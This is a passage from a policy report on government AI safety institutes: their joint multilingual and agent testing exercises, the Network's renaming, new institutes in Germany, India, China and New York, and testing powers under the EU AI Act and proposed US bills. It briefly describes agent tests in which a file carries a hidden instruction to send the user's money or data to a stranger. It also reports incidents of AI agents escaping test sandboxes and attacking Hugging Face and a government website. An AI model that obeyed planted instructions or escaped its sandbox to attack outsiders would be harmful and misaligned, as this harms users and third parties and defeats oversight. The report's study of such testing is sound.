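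In the second exercise, people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, with at least one model scoring about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

The hacking tests that accompanied this exercise went more smoothly than the first round. The teams agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. This shortened the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

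The third exercise tested agents, which can take harmful actions as well as describe them. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nobody could lose real money or data. Some tasks were open requests to commit fraud. Others were innocent requests to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. On average, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%.

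An agent could fail these tests without behaving dangerously, by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by using its tools badly. The French team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and advised reporting each kind of task separately.

The Canadian team found that when the user's own request was innocent, the agents often appeared safer in Farsi than in English. But their tool use failed more often in Farsi, and they only partly carried out many harmful tasks that they completed in English. The team concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi rather than more cautious, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A country that tested only in English would have missed this, and one that looked only at the pass rates would have mistaken lower capability for caution.

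In the hacking part of the exercise, three members changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) names the EU AI Office as one of the three. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for better models, and by April 2026 UK AISI had found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

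Another lesson is harder to use because Seah and colleagues report it inconsistently. In their statistical analysis, Model E did worse as they raised its "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random. In their list of key findings, they attribute the decline to the other model. The charts support the statistical analysis, but the mistake matters because the document is meant to teach other evaluators how to choose settings.

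### A new name and a first guide

In early December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator of the network, which the United States had been the first to chair.

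The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for errors and state how uncertain they are. They should also choose settings that suit the purpose, report each evaluation separately, write findings that non-specialists can understand, and consider other languages and cultures.

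It is hard to imagine a competent scientist objecting to any of this. The five open questions involve more difficult choices:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause real harm;
- what to test first when time and money are short;
- which methods and results to keep secret;
- how flexible a standard report should be;
- how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, and not just the model inside it.

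Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guide is for outside evaluators and other organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guide covers tests that software can mark and draws heavily on NIST's draft guidance.

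Its most practical advice is to divide the test questions into three groups. The members suggest that evaluators explore with two to five questions, use 70% to 80% to improve their prompts, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators who keep rewriting their prompts and measuring the effect on the same questions will get a score that overstates the model's ability on new ones.

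This works well for a large test but less well for a small one. With 100 questions, an evaluator might keep 25 for the end. If the model answers 15 of those 25 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is about 41% to 77%, which is too wide for most comparisons. The members acknowledge that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each group matters more.

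The guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how models tend to behave and human uplift trials. Governments learn the most about serious dangers from these tests. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although the members gave that as their example of shared guidance in 2024. Starting with automated tests is sensible, since new evaluators will probably run them first. But a government that receives a worrying score from another member still has no shared guidance on how to interpret it.

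Some members have since proposed answers to the open questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which AISI describes as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details such as weapons-related test questions and successful jailbreaks. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

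### Whether the Network's work became narrower

The joint tests give little support to the claim in CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* that the December decision changed the network's mandate as well as its name. From the beginning, the institutes said that they were studying how to test models and that the scores were not the main point. They started by comparing answers to school mathematics problems, so "measurement" is a reasonable name for their subject.

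The Network's original plans went beyond testing. At the launch, the members also agreed on a research agenda for AI-generated content, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and on six principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI. Neither subject appears in the UK government's announcement of the new name or in the list of agreed points. The mission statement referred to minimising harm, while the 2025 announcement emphasised that public trust helps countries adopt AI. The members now disagree about whether an evaluation needs a theory of harm.

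The new name therefore describes the joint tests more accurately, but it also makes it easier for members to neglect their other promises. The Australian, Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names.

The change of name probably also helped keep the Americans involved. The full reports on the second and third exercises don't list the United States as a participant, although American staff helped analyse the second exercise and the third used CAISI's version of a hacking benchmark. CAISI, which had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, then hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Pursuing those aims in a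 group named after AI safety institutes would have been awkward, though the link between the American position and the new name is an inference.

### What the Network lacks

No treaty binds the members. They describe the Network as a "forum", and a government that stops sharing its results breaks no obligation.

The founding documents do not give the Network its own budget or staff. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* announced more than $11 million, but this money came from separate governments and foundations for research on AI-generated content. South Korea, for example, promised $1.8 million a year through its own institute, and the Knight Foundation promised $3 million.

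Each joint test therefore depends on what members are willing to contribute. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations suggested that unequal funding might give some institutes more influence than others. This has happened to some extent, since Britain is the coordinator and its software is widely used. But Singapore, probably on a much smaller budget, led the multilingual work in two exercises because it was willing to organise that work.

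Membership also doesn't give an institute the right to access developers' models. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. The third included a closed model, but nothing in the report suggests that the institutes had access to it before release. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two American developers to temporarily withhold new models from Britain. Although Britain coordinated the Network, its membership gave it no right to either company's models.

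China has its own counterpart body but is not a member. The institutes can test downloadable Chinese models, but they have no common channel for warning a Chinese developer about a dangerous flaw or learning what Chinese testers have found. As long as one member says it participates to counter authoritarian influence, China is unlikely to be invited or to accept.

### Where two countries do more

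Cooperation between Britain and the United States is more advanced than the Network's joint work. The Atlantic Council notes that the Seoul Statement built on agreements between pairs of governments, and the Centre for Future Generations had already cited British and American work on evaluations as a promising example. In November 2024 the Network was still comparing scores on school mathematics. By then the British and American institutes had jointly tested a model from Anthropic, Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*.

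In July 2026, while the Network was completing a guide to automated tests, the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. They have also written a paper together on how to read test records, and the Network's guide recommends it to other evaluators.

Two institutes can work faster than a larger group, partly because they have fewer people to consult. They also have more to exchange, since both have agreements with leading developers and staff who can handle secret information. A finding about a new way to attack power stations is much easier to share with one close ally than with nine governments, some of which have little experience of testing models.

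Smaller groups can also raise money more easily. Britain's Alignment Project, which Canada's institute joined at the start, has raised far more than governments and foundations pledged at the San Francisco launch, although some of that money came from AI companies.

Hersey worried in 2024 that cooperation might suffer because Britain seemed reluctant to make developers submit their models and the American institute's future was uncertain. Both concerns were reasonable, though the American institute survived. Britain's access to models still depended on voluntary agreements when the White House reportedly made its request in September 2026.

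Other members benefit from this partnership only when the two governments decide to share their findings. Kenya could read the assessment of Kimi K3 because the institutes published it. If the institutes had found a similar danger in an unreleased American model, the Network's mission statement would not have required them to tell Kenya.

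## The institutes founded since 2024 and whether they form a new wave

A government that can't rely on its partners' findings has good reason to found its own testing body. Since February 2024, eight national governments have founded or promised one, and China has an association with a similar role abroad. New York State joined them in November 2026 with a testing programme at a public university.

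Soon after the Paris summit of February 2025, Kore and Dhawan described a "second wave" of institutes in India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel. They were premature about Germany, whose government did not decide to found an institute until June 2026. Whether there has been a wave depends on what counts as a founding and how many foundings are required.

### A test for a wave

A wave here means that at least three national governments found testing bodies within a year, for related reasons and on the pattern of the first institutes. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but without them any two announcements could count as a wave. The reasons are related if the governments were responding to the same event or danger. The new bodies follow the pattern if they are state-backed, technical, and meant to test advanced AI models and advise officials.

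The first wave passes easily, since Britain, the United States and Japan acted within 15 weeks of one another, around the first summit.

An institute is announced when a government commits to founding it, staffed when people are doing its work, and testing when it evaluates frontier models. Announcements are the right way to date a wave because they mark when governments decide to found institutes, but an institute that has only been announced can't yet give ministers any information about a model.

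| Body | Founded or announced | Host | Legal basis | Main tasks | Stage on public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Testing methods, multilingual tests | Testing, in joint exercises |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body | Government decision, later the AI Basic Act | Evaluation, policy research, cooperation | Testing, in joint exercises |
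| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Research, guidance on evaluation | Staffed; contributes to joint exercises |
| France | January 2025 | Four existing bodies | Government decision; no new legal entity | Evaluation, security research | Testing, in joint exercises |
| India | January 2025 | IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | Government decision | Research and tools, through partners | Partners doing research |
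| China | February 2025 | Association of existing institutions | Association, not a government agency | International exchange | Some members test models |
| Brazil | February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Environmental applications | Announced |
| Kenya | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Takes part in the Network | Unclear |
| Australia | November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Testing, advice to government | Staffed |
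| Germany | June 2026 | Federal Office for Information Security and Federal Network Agency | Decision of the National Security Council | Assessing models, advising government, standards | Staffed from existing agencies |
| New York State | January 2026; testing programme added in November | Binghamton University | State decision | Testing, research, training of experts | Testing announced |

The joint exercises are weak evidence of frontier testing, because most of the models tested were some way behind the best. None of the newer bodies is known to have published anything comparable to UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview.

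Kenya is difficult to classify. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists it among the countries that have established institutes, and it belongs to the Network. But membership does not prove that an institute exists, since Australia joined the Network and ran joint tests a year before it announced one. Brazil's plan is clearer but further from the original model. According to Kore and Dhawan, the institute it announced at the Paris summit would focus on environmental applications, which have little to do with testing models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking infrastructure.

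### Germany's institute

Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement on AI safety science in May 2024. Its National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, approved an institute more than two years later, on 8 June 2026.

Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have prompted the decision. Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reported that the model had found software flaws, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades, and that the German government did not at first get access to it. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government on them. He named the British institute as an example to follow.

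The German digital industry association Bitkom argued that Germany should follow the British model "as closely as possible" (The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*). Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper, complained that the federal government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. In August, two months after the decision, OpenAI disclosed in the German parliament's lobbying register that it too was campaigning for an institute and offering its experience from abroad (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)). Its support is understandable, because a tester without legal powers places little burden on a developer.

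The institute Germany started is rather different from the British one. It began as a "virtual" institution that borrows staff from two existing agencies: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is the national cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act in Germany. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this core was already at work in early August and had begun exchanges with British and French counterparts. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, with Berlin as its first seat.

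The two agencies divide the work between security and safety. *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, a dpa-AFX news report, explains that the BSI handles "security", meaning the protection of AI systems against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles "safety", meaning unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical program missing a tumour.

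This division works for cars and tumours, but less well for the incidents that have alarmed governments most. If an AI agent leaves its test environment and attacks a company unconnected to the test, that is a safety failure, because nobody intended the attack, but it is also a cyberattack. The BSI investigated the case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*.

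The institute's scope is also unsettled. Pralle and colleagues read the council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has since promised a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. The institute is to assess both the opportunities and the risks of advanced models, and to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society. Bitkom wants it limited to threats to national security and technological sovereignty. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and policing. Germany is having this argument before its institute is fully built, whereas Britain had it when Peter Kyle removed bias from an existing institute's remit.

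Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute should test more than the general-purpose models covered by the AI Act. A model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text might be useless as a chatbot but still help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that defining frontier AI too broadly would overstretch the institute.

The choice of hosts may be the biggest problem. The German government says the institute will not regulate, but both agencies that run it do. A developer that lends the institute an unreleased model might fear that the Federal Network Agency will use what it learns to ask the European Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about particular developers. That is sensible for a separate institute, but it is hard to see how it could work while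 the agencies' own employees make up the institute's staff.

A separate legal form would help. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company wholly owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the German agency that funds high-risk innovation. If legislation allowed it, such a company could pay experts more than comparable federal employees and carry money from one year to the next. The government would keep control because, as sole shareholder, it would appoint the director and could issue instructions. In July it had not yet decided on a legal form. It also has not decided where the second phase will be based, and Saarland, which competed with Munich and several other cities, still hopes to host it.

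mobiFlip reported, based on the government's answers to parliamentary questions, that by late October the BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had not tested Mythos itself. That was more than four months after Wildberger named Mythos as the kind of model the institute should test quickly. On 13 November the Bundestag debated a motion by the Greens to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body, among other things, and then sent it to committee (Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026)). As an opposition party, the Greens have an interest in making the institute look weak, but the evidence so far gives their criticism some support.

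### India's hub and partners

India announced its institute in January 2025, days before it co-chaired the Paris summit. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the IT ministry's national AI programme, and sets the priorities. Universities and other research institutions do most of the technical work.

To find out whether a chatbot's safeguards hold in Tamil, for example, the hub can ask a university whose researchers already work on the language, which is quicker than recruiting a team in Delhi. This is a considerable advantage in a country with so many languages, as the Network's multilingual tests showed.

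Some of the work began before the institute was founded. In October 2024 the ministry selected eight research projects on responsible AI, whose subjects included reducing bias, removing the effect of some training data from a model, explaining a model's decisions and auditing algorithms. The institute later became the official body for this kind of research. These subjects are closer to the British institute's 2023 remit than to its current work.

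The design is poorly suited to pre-deployment testing. A developer that shares an unreleased model wants as few people as possible to have access to it, but a network of universities would spread it across more people and computers, with different standards of security. University researchers also rarely have clearance to see classified information about biological weapons. The hub could run these tests itself, but it would then need to hire specialists, which the design was meant to avoid.

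### China's association

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is looser still. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association introduced itself to foreign experts in Paris in February 2025.

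The association mainly gives Chinese experts a common way to take part in international discussions. Its members still do research under their own names. Foreign institutes can contact the association to discuss testing methods, but it doesn't have a large technical staff of its own to run a joint evaluation.

Some testing of frontier models does take place in China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an analysis of leading models that covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. But the laboratory also develops models, unlike the British and American institutes. A member of the association can both develop and test models, which is close to the arrangement that Rishi Sunak complained about in 2023.

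Whether the association counts as state-backed is debatable. Several members belong to the state, and it could hardly represent China abroad without official approval. But it is not a government agency, and it is unclear which official would have to act if one of its members discovered a serious danger. China may also have less need for a separate institute, because companies must already file many generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public.

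### New York's university programme

On 10 November 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, announced an AI testing programme that Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes as the first run by an American state. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, will do the testing. More than 80 scientists from across the state will contribute, using computers that belong to Empire AI, a partnership between the state, universities and private donors.

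Hochul made almost the same argument as Sunak had three years earlier. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said. She also told reporters that Washington should have acted, and that companies in a global race would not protect people by themselves.

The centre's job is to test frontier systems independently, conduct scientific research and train AI safety experts, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* adds that the researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems, whether the systems can produce dangerous results and whether they compromise privacy. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the centre's leaders, wants to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves, to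 stop agents from escaping their sandboxes. This would also help developers, since several of the 2026 incidents began when an agent escaped a supposedly closed test.

The centre's researchers will report their findings, and public officials will decide how to respond. CBS News therefore exaggerates when it describes the centre as a way to "police" technology companies.

They will also have much less access than the federal testers. As Engadget points out, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. The researchers can presumably use a released model as any customer would, and try to defeat its safeguards. They can study an open-weight model much more thoroughly. But the announcement gives them no access to a closed model before its release, or to a version without safeguards. If a company offers its most dangerous model only to approved partners, as Anthropic did with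 Mythos 5.1, the centre won't be able to test that model unless the company approves the centre too.

The RAISE Act, a new state law, will help a little. It requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on, they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A tester could compare what a company has written about its safeguards with how the released model behaves. But Engadget notes that the law will not provide access to unreleased models.

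Hochul had already announced the centre in January, though the November headlines imply that it is new. It had a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, and $25 million from the State University. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* described it then as an academic centre for basic technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. In November it gained a public role testing frontier systems independently, which Daws (2026) emphasises in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*.

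New York's centre has an advantage over CAISI in its current form because university researchers normally publish their work and don't need the White House's approval to do so. Developers also can't punish the centre for a harsh report by withholding their next model, because it doesn't depend on them for early access. It does depend on the governor and on private donors, one of whom also chairs the board of Empire AI, but it doesn't test their products.

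### From summits to incidents

Governments launched the institutes of 2024 and early 2025 around the time of AI summits and related meetings. Singapore designated its institute during the Seoul summit in May 2024. South Korea, which co-hosted that summit, and Canada both opened institutes in November, when the Network first met in San Francisco. France, India and China presented their bodies in the weeks around the Paris summit, and Brazil announced one at the summit.

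A summit gives a government a deadline and an audience, and it gives ministers an incentive to announce an institute before anyone has worked out what it will do. This may explain why some of these bodies began as new names for existing institutions. The Seoul Statement also encouraged cooperation between institutes, and a country that wanted to take part needed a body to represent it.

By 2026 governments were worried about particular models. Germany is the best case for comparing this motive with the earlier international promise, because both applied to it. It had signed the Seoul Statement in 2024, and researchers had proposed a broad institute in October 2025, but the National Security Council did not act until about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Wählisch also mentions a public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos to attack the German financial system.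 The Seoul promise probably made the decision easier but had not been enough to prompt action.

Incidents involving agents came too late to explain that decision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and UK AISI had its own incident later that month. But both were part of the background when the German institute started work in August and when Hochul announced her programme in November.

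They had a more direct effect in Australia. In September Australians learned that an OpenAI model had hacked a government website. On 10 November, the day of Hochul's announcement, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that companies would have to tell the government about security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. Australia already had an institute, but the government now wanted an authority that could also impose penalties.

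The change of motive changes what a government needs from a testing body. A country can contribute usefully to international work on methods with downloadable models and good translators. If it is worried about another model like Mythos, it needs early access to that model and people who know how to attack a network. Germany founded its institute because of that worry, but so far has the resources for little more than international work on methods.

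### The case for a new wave

The simplest argument for a wave is the number of new institutes. Five national governments founded institutes between May 2024 and January 2025, and China and Brazil followed within weeks. Each of the five cited or copied something from the first institutes, and most joined them in the Network. Wählisch listed eleven jurisdictions with an institute by September 2026, including the European Union, whose AI Office does similar testing.

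Governments have also continued to found institutes despite events that might have discouraged them. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the American administration openly mocked the subject. Australia still announced an institute that November, with "safety" in its name. Germany announced AISI Deutschland the following year, with the S standing for both safety and security. These decisions suggest that governments did not see institutes as a passing fashion of the Bletchley period.

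The idea is no longer limited to national governments. New York's programme suggests that a state which doubts the federal government will do the work may try to do some of it alone. Britain is also offering to help newcomers. When Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on control of AI, he promised to open the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Unlike the first three institutes, a new one could start with tested software and British advice.

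### The case against it

Sceptics can reply that many of these foundings created very little. Singapore gave a new title to a centre that had existed since 2022. France's institute brings together four existing organisations that specialise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. China formed an association, Germany borrowed staff from two agencies, and New York announced the same centre twice. If a wave means new testers, counting the named institutes overstates its size.

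This objection is partly right, but it also applies to the first wave. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce, CAISI was part of NIST from the start, and Japan put its institute inside an existing agency. A better question is whether the new title changed the work. It did in Singapore, where the centre went on to lead the Network's multilingual tests. It may do so in New York, since testing frontier systems for the state is a more specific task than basic research, but it is too early to tell in Germany.

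The lack of early access is a more serious problem. As far as is publicly known, only the British and American institutes regularly test leading American models before release, and even Britain lost some of that access for a time in autumn 2026. Smaller institutes have less to offer developers and less influence in Washington. The German government's experience with Mythos is probably typical.

Still, early access cannot be part of the definition, because Japan's institute, which everyone counts in the first wave, did not list testing unreleased models among its first tasks. An institute can also do valuable work on released models, especially in languages that American developers test poorly. But it can't give its government much warning of a model's dangers if it first sees the model when the public does.

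The last objection is that these bodies have done little testing of their own. Joint exercises are not a full answer, because several members supplied annotators or repeated tests that another institute had designed. The newer institutes are far behind Britain and the United States on the third stage of the scale, testing frontier models, and some have given no public sign that they intend to catch up.

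### One wave in 2024, and perhaps the start of another

By the stated test, there was a second wave, and it ended in early 2025. Five national governments set up bodies within nine months, well under the test's one-year limit. Their reasons were related, because each founding followed the summits and the promises made there. The bodies in Singapore, South Korea and Canada fit the original model well, and those three are enough to meet the test. France's fits the model in function but not in form, and India's fits it only partly. Kore and Dhawan were therefore right that a second wave formed, but they wrongly counted some bodies as part of it.

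The evidence for another wave in 2026 is much weaker. Only two national governments, Australia's and Germany's, committed to new institutes between November 2025 and November 2026. Including New York State would make three in just under a year, but their reasons would still differ, because Australia announced its institute months before Mythos became public. Germany and New York both wanted to avoid depending on what companies disclose about dangerous models, but one country and one American state are too few to count as a wave.

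Counting new institutes may also understate how strongly governments reacted to the events of 2026. Most countries that had promised to cooperate on AI safety already had an institute by then, so they responded in ways that don't add to the number of testing institutes. Australia planned a regulator, and Britain promised its institute more money and announced the AI Biosecurity Lab.

Of the ten countries that signed the Seoul Statement, Italy now appears to be the only one without its own institute. A third wave would therefore have to come mainly from countries outside that group. Most of them have fewer specialists than Germany and less influence over American developers, and even Germany has not yet managed to test the model that prompted it to act. Some may prefer Burnham's offer of British help to founding an institute, provided that Britain is allowed to share what it learns.

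## What legal powers an institute should have

Most institutes can only ask developers for access to their models. The European Union has given a testing body stronger powers, and several members of the US Congress want to do the same.

The weakest power is to request access, which a company may refuse. A body that can demand information can obtain documents such as the developer's own test results. If it can compel access to the model, it can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. Some governments can also delay a model's release while they test it, block the release, or take the model off the market after launch. Fines support all these powers, because companies could otherwise ignore demands without penalty.

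### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. National authorities oversee most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The office therefore has authority over some of the social harms that Britain removed from its institute's remit.

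The EU's AI Office usually starts with a company's documents. If these don't establish whether the company is complying, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the office evaluate the company's model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the Union, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

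The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets testers ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. These powers go well beyond the published terms of any voluntary agreement with the British or American institute. In April the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had argued that the depth of access affects how rigorous an evaluation is and how much people can trust it.

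If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request better safeguards. The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, a company that does not comply with these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, that is up to €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to refusing access or supplying misleading information.

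In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if the developer appears to have broken the act. This emergency power does not seem to cover a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule.

The act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so the office will often test models that Europeans already use. It has little power over a model that a company offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It may also be short of testers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 people there worked on AI safety, while the British institute has over 100 technical staff. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its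 own secure test environments.

### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal questions within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

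Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models. It sent questions about copyright and training data to about 20 others, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outsiders should carry out the evaluations.

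Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Network of national institutes has no common channel to Chinese developers, so a law that applies to anyone who sells in Europe has an advantage.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", so it is slightly unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq explains that for some AI systems a "simple" request creates no duty to reply. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows fines for not complying with a request made under the act, and the Rhein-Zeitung article describes the requests as binding.

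*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases. "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, since he was describing some letters. The Commission is not publicly known to have compelled access to a model, fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers, so nobody can yet say how well the powers work.

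### The American AI Security Act

The biggest difference between American proposals and European law is when the government would test AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that President Trump's voluntary order of 2 June "lacks real teeth". On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require a government review before release.

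Under the procedure MeriTalk describes, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would then have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

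If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the NSA would normally have until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April with the extension. If the agency recommended stronger safeguards against questions about pathogens, the developer would generally have to add them before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

This last rule protects companies from officials who never reply. It also makes the government's power depend on its budget, because an agency with too few testers would let models through by default. The risk grows if several developers submit models in the same month, or if one often makes substantial modifications, which would require another review.

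The NSA has staff with security clearances and knows a great deal about cyberattacks. But it may also want to use the weaknesses its testers find, and the bill would let it see the weaknesses of every covered model before release. CAISI has published more of its work than the NSA is ever likely to, and would be better suited to the parts of a review that do not need secrecy.

Other American proposals fall at different points on the scale. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could bring a penalty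 of about $91 million.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October without legislative text. Under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and private groups would test the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide saying that enforcement was still open for discussion but could include civil or criminal penalties. Until her colleagues settle that question, it is unclear how much power the framework would give anyone.

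| Power | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Request access | Britain and the United States, through voluntary agreements | – |
| Demand information | EU AI Office | American AI Security Act |
| Compel access | EU AI Office | American AI Security Act |
| Delay release | European Commission, in urgent cases where it suspects an infringement | American AI Security Act, for up to 60 days |
| Block or withdraw | European Commission; US export controls, for foreign users | American AI Security Act, until the developer follows recommendations; House "kill switch" bill |
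| Fine | European Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Schatz–Warner bill, up to $250,000 per violation per day |

### Statutory footing without powers

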